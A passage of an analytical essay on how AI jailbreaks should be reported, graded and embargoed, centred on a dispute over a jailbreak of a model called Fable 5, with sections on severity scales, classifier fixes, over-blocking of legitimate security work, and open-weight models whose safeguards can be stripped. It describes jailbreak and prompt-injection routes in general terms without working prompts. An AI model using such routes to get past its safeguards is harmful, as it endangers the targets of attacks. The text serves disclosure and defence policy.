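All of these parties had a stake in the outcome. Anthropic was losing access to customers and defending its reputation for safety. It was also suing the Pentagon after a dispute over the use of its models in autonomous weapons, though Sacks denied that earlier disputes had anything to do with the order. One reported objection to Anthropic's reviewer, Moussouris, had no bearing on whether the jailbreak was dangerous. According to an unnamed Axios source cited by Kahn, choosing her had made matters worse because the administration considered her a "radical Democrat".

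Moussouris sells advice on handling vulnerabilities and has long campaigned against export controls that hinder defenders, but also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic in which Moussouris denied being paid by Anthropic. CNAS had no product at stake, though a national security think tank could be expected to recommend a larger role for the government.

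Amazon's motives are the hardest to judge. It had a large financial stake in Anthropic's success, so it was unlikely to exaggerate a warning. But it also sells cloud services to the government, and it has declined to discuss what it told officials.

Anthropic later published tests that support its view of the report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Anthropic's statement on the day of the order had mentioned the minor flaws Fable 5 found but not the exploit code. The code doesn't change the conclusion much if a small model can reproduce it, but the omission shows why a developer's summary of a jailbreak of its own model needs checking.

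The researchers tested the technique on flaws that were already known or that they had planted themselves. Weaker models could also find these flaws, so the results were unremarkable. But the tests don't show whether the technique would have exposed a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find. Anthropic's statement that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" describes only what the researchers obtained. If the technique could have obtained much more, Sacks had a point. The published evidence favors Anthropic and Moussouris, but a few tests on harder code would have settled the matter better than either side's public statements.

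### What a coordinated process would have changed

Under the process software companies use, Amazon would have sent the same written report to Anthropic and to a coordinator, who would have tried to reproduce the findings. The coordinator could then have run the same code through other models and tried the technique on harder examples. This shouldn't take more than a few days, and the government would have had the results before it decided whether to act. In fact, Anthropic published its detailed comparison with other models 18 days after the order.

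A coordinator might also have found a temporary measure that both sides could accept. Anthropic can adjust its classifiers to block more requests, so it could have blocked most requests to repair unfamiliar code for a week while the tests went on. Programmers would have complained, but they would have lost much less than they did. The government's measure was a poor match for its concern. It barred a British hospital's security staff from using Fable 5 but did not bar an American criminal. The criminal lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell the two apart.

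Still, the two sides disagreed about more than the facts. An official told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. Someone who thinks that way may regard any gap in Mythos's safeguards as intolerable, whatever other models can do. Tom's Hardware also cites a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak. If so, a process for handling jailbreak reports couldn't have resolved it.

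Even with a coordinator for jailbreaks, Amazon could have called the White House. CERT/CC, the coordinator for software flaws, cannot stop a finder from going to the government, and most people would want the government to hear early about a jailbreak that seemed to threaten national security. But a coordinator would have given officials somewhere to send the report for testing.

### Anthropic's severity scale

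When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed a common scale for grading jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and gives companies and governments a shared way to discuss them.

The draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity or CJS, covers only cybersecurity. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

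- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 goes to output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
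- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse, but the first concerns expertise in hacking and the second concerns expertise in prompting. A jailbreak that produces work impressive to professional hackers but needs fifty carefully written messages each time would score high on capability gain and low on ease. Unreliable output lowers the score for capability gain because, if only one in ten of the vulnerabilities the model reports is real, the attacker still needs enough expertise to pick it out.

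The grader adds the four scores, and the total determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. But if capability gain is zero, the grader stops and assigns CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safe behavior across many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, while a database attack that appears in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

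Adding the scores can hide important differences. Suppose one jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain. It scores 0 on every other axis because a single team spent months on it and it works on only one target. Another jailbreak scores 1 on each axis. Both total 4 and start at the same level, but the first might let a government's hackers shut down a power grid, while the second gives many people a little help with minor attacks.

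Anthropic treats the calculated severity level as a minimum that graders can raise but never lower. They might raise it because the jailbreak produced one especially dangerous result, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, because the developer has no way to block the technique soon, or because the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other unfixed problems. This rule is a sensible protection against a developer that wants to lower a bad score. It protects less well against a developer that scores the axes too low in the first place, since the minimum is calculated from those scores.

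A jailbreak scores higher on the discoverability axis if the researcher posts it on X than if they keep it confidential. This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, because a public jailbreak is more urgent. But if developers ever pay or credit researchers according to the final level, they will reward those who published. They could avoid this by basing rewards on the other three axes.

### Log4Shell and the changing baseline

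Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows that a jailbreak's severity score can change with capability gain even when the model does the same thing. If a jailbroken model finds the flaw today, capability gain is zero, so the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Anthropic also scores two versions set in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, and both receive a higher level.

A severity level therefore needs a date, and a developer should say which tools and models it used for comparison. The level can also fall when the public is no safer. If a careless competitor releases a model that finds difficult flaws for anyone who asks, a jailbreak that gets Anthropic's Fable 5 to find them becomes less severe on this scale. The lower level correctly reflects how much danger the jailbreak adds, but it doesn't measure how much danger the public is in.

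Amazon's finding would presumably rate CJS-0, since less capable models could reproduce everything in the report. Anthropic hasn't published a score for it, though it has said that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by June 30 were minor. We should be a little wary of the scale, because Anthropic proposed it weeks after a damaging dispute and it supports Anthropic's side. The principle behind it is still sound, and security professionals outside Anthropic made the same argument before the scale existed. About 100 of them signed an open letter organized by Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief. In a passage Kahn quotes, the letter describes Mythos-class models as good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks".

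0DIN, the bounty company that tested its catalog of attacks on Claude, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. The score, described in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, reflects how many models and developers a jailbreak affects, how many subjects it works on, and how dangerous the outputs are. A jailbreak that also works on GPT and Gemini scores higher than one that works only on Claude. Anthropic's breadth axis counts attacks and targets but gives no extra points for working on other developers' models.

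The two approaches are compatible. If other models will do something without a jailbreak, bypassing Claude's safeguards adds little danger. If other models would also refuse, but the same jailbreak works on all of them, the danger is greater because an attacker can switch models when one developer fixes the problem. A coordinator would need to know both whether other models comply without a jailbreak and whether the same jailbreak works on them.

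### Who does the scoring

Researchers who find a cyber jailbreak in Fable 5 submit it to Anthropic for review, so in practice Anthropic grades the failures of its own safeguards. It hasn't proposed an independent grader or a way to appeal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers already dispute the severity of reported jailbreaks. A shared scale would at least let the two sides argue about a particular axis. For example, a researcher could present evidence that capability gain should be 3 instead of 1.

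Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) argues that developers shouldn't own the scale either. It favors a body with wider membership, ideally OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance and is already working on a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias, but the argument doesn't depend on which body is chosen. In November, Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed its own CVSS-style system, which also covers scope and ease of deployment. That proposal makes it less likely that each developer will use a different scale. However, the forum is an industry body, so the companies being graded would still control the scale.

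Resilient Cyber also warns against relying too heavily on severity scores. It cites research that found that repairing software flaws in order of their CVSS scores, as companies did for years, was no better than picking flaws at random. A basic CVSS score leaves out whether attackers are using the flaw and whether they can reach the affected computer. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has stopped using these scores to set federal agencies' repair deadlines.

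Jailbreak scores could mislead in the same way. The same technique is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in one that answers questions about its refund policy, and the company often knows better than the developer how much harm the technique could do there. Developers could publish the four separate scores so that each customer can decide which ones matter. They should also report any sign that attackers are already using the technique. Anthropic plans to take such attacks into account in the worst cases. For example, if someone is using a jailbreak to cripple banks or power grids, it promises to start deploying preliminary defenses as soon as it confirms the severity.

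### A grading process inside the government

CNAS proposes that the government grade the severity of jailbreaks itself. CNAS's proposed axes overlap with Anthropic's, but they cover biology and other subjects as well as cybersecurity.

| What the grader asks | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What can attackers now do that they couldn't before? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests does it work on? | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, within and across subjects |
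| How easily can other people get it and use it? | Discoverability and ease of weaponization | Diffusion |
| Does it work in long conversations and when the model acts as an agent? | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that works for one answer might give an attacker a paragraph of advice, while one that keeps working for hours could let an agent carry out most of an attack. Anthropic's scale would probably cover some of this under capability gain, but a grader could easily miss it. But CNAS doesn't say how to combine its four axes, so two officials could agree on all four ratings and still disagree about what to do.

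The proposed process would begin with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which would meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. When someone reported a jailbreak, the agencies would reproduce it, try variations, test it on other developers' models and grade it. They would share the results within the government and decide when the public could hear about the jailbreak.

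The response would then depend on the grade. A minor jailbreak might only need a patch, while a serious one might require the developer to redesign its safeguards, check users' identities or suspend the model. CNAS also suggests protecting the likely targets. If a jailbreak made it easier to attack water utilities, for instance, the government could help them secure their systems. This is one of the best ideas in the proposal because it works even if the developer can't fix the model.

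The testing part of this process would have helped in June. CAISI eventually tested Fable 5's safeguards, both before and after Anthropic improved them, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If officials had asked CAISI for that assessment on Thursday night, they might not have sent the letter on Friday.

The government's power over publication is harder to accept. An agency that could forbid disclosure could also hide a jailbreak that embarrassed the government or a favored company. The NSA has a further conflict of interest because it breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones, and it might find some jailbreaks useful. A safer rule would let the agencies request a delay of fixed length and give the finder their reasons, and an outside body would hear objections.

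Anthropic has promised some of what CNAS wants. It will notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and share new safeguards for testing. It will also take part in a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which an executive order established on June 2. These are voluntary commitments from one developer, and the clearinghouse wasn't designed for jailbreaks.

### How far a fix goes

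To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker.

Moussouris had said two weeks earlier that nobody could meaningfully fix this behavior. Her claim and Anthropic's can both be true. Anthropic showed that it could detect a particular way of getting code repaired and send those requests to Opus 4.8 instead. But a model has to find flaws in code before it can repair them, so anyone whose request gets past the classifier can still use that ability. The 99% figure applies to the reported technique, and Anthropic gave no figure for variations that people might devise to avoid the block.

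Testers who look for new techniques still find them. The UK AI Security Institute developed universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in hours. CNAS reports that the institute also took hours to develop a jailbreak of Fable 5 that worked for single exchanges, and days to extend it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. CNAS doesn't call this jailbreak universal, and Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had found a universal one for Fable 5. CNAS attributes some of the recent success to an automated attack that the institute developed in February 2026, which works on closed models without access to their internal workings.

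In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. Resilient Cyber concludes that jailbreaks are a permanent feature of AI systems. But developers mostly care about how long an attacker needs to find a prompt that works, and imperfect guardrails can still stop most attackers if the search takes long enough.

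By that practical measure, developers differ widely. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. In July, FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard made up entirely of defenses that some developers already use, so the developers of the weaker models could improve them considerably by copying their competitors.

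Repeated attempts can get past safeguards that rarely fail. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the rate for chemical weapons requests was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 20 attempts would have about a 25% chance of at least one success with the first model and 69% with the second. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures and can get banned, but the calculation shows why developers have to detect repeated attempts as well as block individual ones.

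Anthropic relies on this second kind of defense too. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and stop people who succeed. It admits that this hurts its relations with customers, many of whom would presumably prefer that it kept nothing. When engineers can't reliably block a jailbreak, catching the user after a few answers may be the best protection available. This works much better against a month-long hacking campaign than against someone who needs a single set of instructions.

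### The cost of false blocks

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 was already cautious, and the open letter's signatories wrote that security professionals had joked about its cyber protections on the day it was released.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent organizations tried to measure Fable 5's abilities before the suspension. Fable 5 refused some of their test prompts and passed others to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, which took over in 100% of cases on the ProgramBench test. Customers who read these outside evaluations of Fable 5 were therefore partly reading about Opus 4.8. Resilient Cyber reports a similar experience, in which Opus 4.8 took over after a request to Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks.

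Fable 5's classifiers burden security staff most. They deliberately block penetration testing and exploit development, which professionals do every day, because Anthropic can't yet tell who is authorized. They also block a large share of lower-risk work, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find. Moussouris returned to the subject in July in a post titled "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders". A defender who switches from Fable 5 to a less protected model loses some capability, and Anthropic's safeguards don't prevent misuse of that model.

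False blocks are easier to justify in biology. According to Anthropic, its tests show that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find anywhere else. But its tests of Amazon's technique suggest that attackers gained nothing they couldn't get from less capable models. Anthropic still subjected programmers to more false blocks to stop that technique, and two months later it loosened the biology safeguards to reduce false blocks there. The biology change may well have been right, but the cyber change looks more like a condition for getting the model back online than a response to the danger.

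A fix can block most attacks by making the model refuse almost everything, so a developer that announces one should publish the share of harmless requests it newly blocks as well as the share of attacks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that scores models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and tests whether their refusals hold up under common kinds of attack. A developer could run a test like this before and after each fix.

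### What an embargo is for when a fix is partial

An embargo on publishing a software flaw normally lasts until the company has fixed it. An embargo on a jailbreak would never end if it had to last until the model could resist every variation. A shorter embargo can still give the developer time to block the reported technique and have an outside tester try some obvious variations. Other developers can use that time to check whether the technique works on their models.

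The developer should search its records to see whether anyone used the technique before it was reported. Anthropic has to start this search quickly because it keeps Fable 5 data for only 30 days. Reducing the classifier's false blocks can take months, but that work doesn't require secrecy, and people whose requests are wrongly blocked can help.

These jobs take weeks at most if the developer takes the report seriously. Anthropic trained its new classifier within 18 days of the government's order, though under unusual pressure. Extending an embargo also adds less and less protection. If government testers can find their own jailbreaks in hours or days, so can some well-funded attackers, and secrecy mainly stops people who would have copied the published prompt.

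The length of an embargo should depend on the severity of the jailbreak. Amazon's finding hardly needed one, because other models would already do the same work for anyone who asked. Moussouris described the finding publicly within days, before Anthropic had trained the new classifier. This did more good than harm, because Fable 5 was offline at the time and the public would otherwise have had to choose between Sacks's word and Anthropic's.

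Someone who finds a universal jailbreak that gives experts new help with cyberattacks should wait several weeks before publishing anything about it. The finder could then publish the severity scores, the results of the outside test and a general account of the weakness. The exact prompt can stay private for longer if close variations still work. If the developer wants to delay the rest, it should have to show what it has tried and why the outside tester could still get through.

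## What cheap copies of models do to disclosure norms

An embargo on a jailbreak protects people only if the developer can change something before it ends. Anthropic could do this in June because everyone used Fable 5 through services that ran its safeguards, so one new classifier covered every user. The developer of an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded has no comparable way to reach them.

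Coordinated disclosure assumes that one maker is responsible for the product, that a fix will reach the people who use it, and that an embargo gives the maker time to act before attackers find the flaw. Cheap copying can make any of these assumptions false, depending on what someone copies.

### Weights, safeguards, equivalents and prompts

People who call models cheap to reproduce may mean that anyone can download a model's weights (its parameters), or that anyone can strip the safeguards from the download. They may also mean that a rival can train a model that performs about as well, or that a jailbreak prompt spreads as easily as any other text.

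Copying published weights costs little more than the storage, but running them can be expensive. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, that is 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory, so most people who want to use such a model have to rent servers or pay a company that hosts it. Smaller models can run at home, and *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the most advanced models by a year or less. Copying weights breaks the assumption that a fix reaches users, because the developer can't alter a file on someone else's machine.

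Attackers often don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves. In Van hamme's *Jailbreaking*, a security researcher points out that anyone can download capable models with the safeguards already gone. Disclosure norms rely on a model having one responsible maker, which is no longer true when a stranger posts an altered version of a company's model. The company didn't make the version that attackers use, and the stranger has no security team and doesn't want bug reports.

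Building an equivalent model is by far the most expensive kind of copying, and only well-funded organizations can do it. Still, matching a leading model costs much less than building it first. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) lists estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, from January 2026. The two score about 150 and 148 on Epoch AI's general index of ability, but Kimi K2.5 apparently took about one-eleventh as much computing to train. The GPT-5 computing estimate is speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different.

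*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level may fall about 60-fold a year, though its data leave out closed models whose training outsiders cannot estimate well. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the cost of the most advanced training runs grows 3.5-fold a year. A company may spend more each year to stay in front and still lose its lead in months. This limits what an embargo can achieve, because secrecy about a jailbreak no longer protects the public once another model offers the same help without safeguards.

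A jailbreak prompt is easy to copy, and a leak ends the embargo at once. The embargo can also end when someone else finds the same jailbreak. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports security researcher Himanshu Anand's view that the usual 90-day disclosure window for software flaws depends on assumptions that no longer hold, including that the person reporting a flaw is probably the only one who has noticed it. Anand was discussing software, but his point also applies to jailbreaks that combine public techniques.

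The developer of a closed model can block a leaked jailbreak prompt, but nobody can recall leaked or published weights. A leaked prompt may therefore do less lasting damage than a copied model, even though the prompt is free to copy and the model is expensive to copy.

### Why a patched release leaves the old model in use

Suppose the developer of an open-weight model receives a jailbreak report, retrains the model to refuse the new wording, and publishes version 1.1. A bank that uses the model for customer service may switch, but anyone who prefers version 1.0 can keep it, alter it and pass it on. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains that a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, improve the safeguards on existing copies or withdraw the model.

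Old software also stays in use for years, but an office that runs an outdated browser mainly endangers itself, so it has a reason to update. Someone who wants help with ransomware has a reason to keep using an old version of a model, because it lacks the safeguard that would block the request.

Version 1.1 won't stop that person for long either. In July 2026, CAISI, the US government's testing center, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on what was then probably the most capable open-weight model. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers added a public jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. These results would be moderately good news for a closed model, but CAISI warns that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well the model resists malicious prompts. The results therefore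 show only how hard it is to misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts.

Some dangerous work didn't require a jailbreak. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved developing software exploits as an agent, and the model never refused. AISI likewise found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

A determined attacker therefore learns very little from a report that a certain prompt jailbreaks GLM-5.2. Van hamme argues that someone who relies on prompts has to keep up with changing defenses, while someone who has altered their own copy has nothing more to do. Whoever found the prompt has learned something about how the model refuses, which may interest other researchers, but hasn't found the main way to bypass its safeguards.

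A company that hosts an open model for paying customers, however, can put classifiers around it and ban accounts, so a jailbreak that gets past those defenses should be treated like a jailbreak of a closed model. Researchers should notify the host, which may not be the developer. A jailbreak found on an open model may also work on closed ones, as many of the jailbreaks that Zou and colleagues found in 2023 did, and then the developers of the closed models need to be told.

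Prompt injection is different because its victim is the model's user. If a hidden instruction in an email can take over an office assistant built on GLM-5.2, the office will want a safer version and will probably install it. CAISI tried 31 public attacks of this kind, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. Attacks designed for the model were more successful, though they took longer to work than on other open models. Someone who finds a new attack can reasonably follow the ordinary process of telling the developer, waiting for an improved release and then publishing, since most people at risk can protect themselves by updating.

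### Whom to tell about an open-weight model

If there is little reason to keep a jailbreak of an open model secret, what the model can do without its safeguards may be more important to report than the jailbreak itself. Suppose a researcher discovers that an open model can find serious flaws in the software that controls water pumps. The developer, the sites that distribute the model, the government and the utilities could each use that information differently.

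A developer can't withdraw a model once other people have copies of it. It can still improve the service it runs itself and reconsider what to include in its next release, so it's worth telling the developer about a vulnerability. But there is little reason to delay publication until it replies.

A report about an open model is far more useful if it reaches the developer before the weights are published. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that Moonshot released that model in October and its weights in November. For those few weeks, Moonshot controlled Kimi K3.1 Pro much as OpenAI controls a closed model, and could have delayed publishing the weights. Developers of open models could routinely let outsiders test a model through a service first and state publicly when they intend to release the weights.

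Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove an altered model. This would stop casual users, but anyone who already had the file could post it elsewhere. Companies that rent out computing power or run models for others may have more influence over the largest models, which few attackers can run on their own equipment. These companies could watch for the dangerous use and close accounts, provided someone tells them what to look for.

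Governments can test the claim, warn the utilities and help them prepare. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model's release, when people could already download it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones yet. Early warning is most useful to governments for open models, because they can't order a recall after release. Still, a voluntary American framework would have limited influence over developers in China, who release many of the best open models.

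The likely victims matter most in the water-pump example, because the company that makes the control software can repair it. The finder should report the flaws to that company and observe an embargo while it fixes them. This is ordinary coordinated disclosure, except that the fix belongs in the software under attack rather than the model.

Even that embargo needs more care than it used to, because attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. In June, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) described tests in which Mythos, a closed model with restricted access, built eight working attacks from 18 Firefox security patches. By October, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) had shown that the open-weight GLM 5.3 could do similar work for roughly $1,000 per exploit, using Firefox fixes whose code was public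 but which users hadn't yet received. Software makers should therefore leave as little time as possible between publishing a fix and delivering it.

Public-health and security agencies should be the first to hear about a finding related to biological weapons, because no company can protect people from those weapons with a software update. Individuals could do little with a public warning, and its details might lead other people to a model they hadn't thought of using.

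Trying to get a model removed from every site also hurts defenders. In July, when commercial models refused to analyze the attack on Hugging Face's systems, the company's staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article answered that a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week, while a hospital can't. Both points are plausible, and they suggest telling defenders what a model can do while leaving it available to them, at least when the danger is hacking.

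### Software whose maker has gone out of business

Security researchers already deal with software that has no developer to report flaws to. When a software company closes, its programs may keep running in factories and hospitals for years. Since no patch will come, the sensible course for someone who finds a flaw in one of these programs is to warn the organizations still using it. They may be able to disconnect the program, replace it or pay someone else to repair it.

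Owners may get better at doing this themselves. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) anticipates that organizations will use AI agents to find and patch flaws in other companies' products without waiting for the makers, as some already do with open-source software. If so, a program could stay reasonably safe long after its maker disappears.

An open-weight developer is usually still in business, but it has no more control over old copies of its model than a bankrupt company has over old copies of its software. In both cases, there is no point in delaying disclosure until the maker responds. People who use abandoned software are normally the ones in danger, so they will welcome a warning and a patch. But someone who has a model without safeguards may be the attacker, who won't install anything that makes the model less useful.

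The precedent therefore supports warning potential targets and helping them repair their own systems, but not publishing everything about the model. An owner of abandoned software may need technical details to fix it, but a water utility needs to know which of its pumps are vulnerable and has no use for instructions on getting a model to attack them.

### What happens to a $1,000 job

Even when nobody copies a model, its abilities get cheaper, and this affects how long secrecy is useful. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. If a difficult job costs $1,000 to do with a model today and its price follows that average, it will cost about $77 after one year and about $6 after two. A hundred attempts would cost $100,000 now and about $600 in two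 years.

For an embargo, the price decline over a few months matters more. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, puts the decline at about 47% a quarter, so the $1,000 job would cost about $530 at the end of a 90-day embargo. A drop of that size would seldom make something only a government could afford affordable to everyone. The change is much larger under a secrecy agreement with no end date, since the price falls by more than 99% within two years.

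The rate varies widely around this average. Costs fall at a rate of 75-fold a year just after models first reach a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the slower rate, the $1,000 job would still cost about $213 after one year and $45 after two. Estimates also depend on the test and the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the annual fall at five- to tenfold, and the earlier estimates it cites range from about threefold to a thousandfold.

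All these figures measure the price of using a model, which is only a rough guide to the cost of reproducing one. In Roodman and Bye's main example, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a hard science exam in January 2025 at 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. OpenAI sold both models through its own service, so the price could fall 725-fold without anyone outside OpenAI getting a copy of either model or escaping its safeguards.

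Prices can also fall because chips improve or because competitors force a developer to accept a smaller profit, and a drop for either reason doesn't show how much a copier would have to spend on data, researchers and training. A cheap model that scores as well as an expensive one on science questions may still be much worse at planning an attack. Copying can also become cheap without any fall in the price of use. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the cost of copying it drops to almost nothing, even if using it costs as much as before.

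AISI's figures come closer to what an attacker would pay. At advertised prices, one long run through a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than both. So the comparable open model, GLM-5.2, cost roughly half as much to run. That saving would help an attacker, but much less than being free of a developer's monitoring.

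### How far behind the best open models are

The strongest reason to keep using embargoes is that open models are still less capable than the best closed ones. While that remains true, blocking a jailbreak of the leading closed model denies attackers capabilities they can't get from a model they download.

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models as the time since a closed model first performed as well as the best open one does now. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such estimates, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimates the gap for hacking alone. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent estimate and gives it in days.

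| Date | Source | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | General | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Lee and Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

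These estimates come from different tests, so the table doesn't show a steady trend. AISI's own comparison suggests that the gap in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months seen through most of 2025. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the general gap reopened in 2025 after briefly closing the year before.

The smallest estimates of the gap may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from faulty hosting of open models during the private tests. AISI, however, says it probably underestimated open models slightly because it didn't try to get the best performance from them. Given this evidence, a lead of roughly three to seven months seems reasonable.

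AISI built three new simulated networks with stronger defenses than its earlier ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on them, though neither model completed the hardest network. In June, the US government had considered Mythos 5 dangerous enough to bar foreign nationals from using it, and by November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

Five months is short, but it's longer than a 90-day embargo and much longer than Anthropic needed to train its new classifier. An embargo on a jailbreak of a leading model can therefore serve its purpose before open models catch up. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. The delay is only useful if defenders do this before it ends.

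### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Some safeguards might still work even when an attacker has the whole model. The most promising idea is to remove dangerous material from the model's training data, so that someone who removes its refusals has less to uncover.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested models trained on data from which the researchers had filtered material relevant to biological threats. The researchers then trained the models further to try to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) of this training. They did better than models with other protections in every comparison but one. Combining the filter with other safeguards strengthened the protection further.

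The filter's effect also lasted through harmless changes to the models. People often adapt open models to new tasks, which can accidentally weaken ordinary safeguards. But training the filtered models further on a collection of Wikipedia articles didn't change their scores on the biology questions.

The protection had weak spots. One kind of tampering worked surprisingly well when the test used multiple-choice questions. A determined group could also continue the training longer than the researchers did, or get the missing information elsewhere and ask the model to explain it. Filtering is harder to apply to hacking, because a model that helps programmers repair flaws has to understand them. So this evidence is encouraging for biology, where jailbreaks worry developers most, but we can learn little from it about cyberattacks, where the open-closed gap is best documented.

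Filtering would make some reports about open models useful again. If a tester finds before release that a supposedly filtered model still knows how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the developer can remove what it missed. After release, nobody could close that gap. Developers that rely on filtering therefore have a particular reason to invite outside testing before they release a model.

### Attackers who take the easiest route

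Another reply is that most attackers need neither a new jailbreak nor the best open model. Axios notes that most cyberattacks exploit known flaws that companies haven't patched. Van hamme expects attackers to choose whatever takes the least effort, which may well be a model with its safeguards already removed. The hackers in Cisco Talos's logs often did the same.

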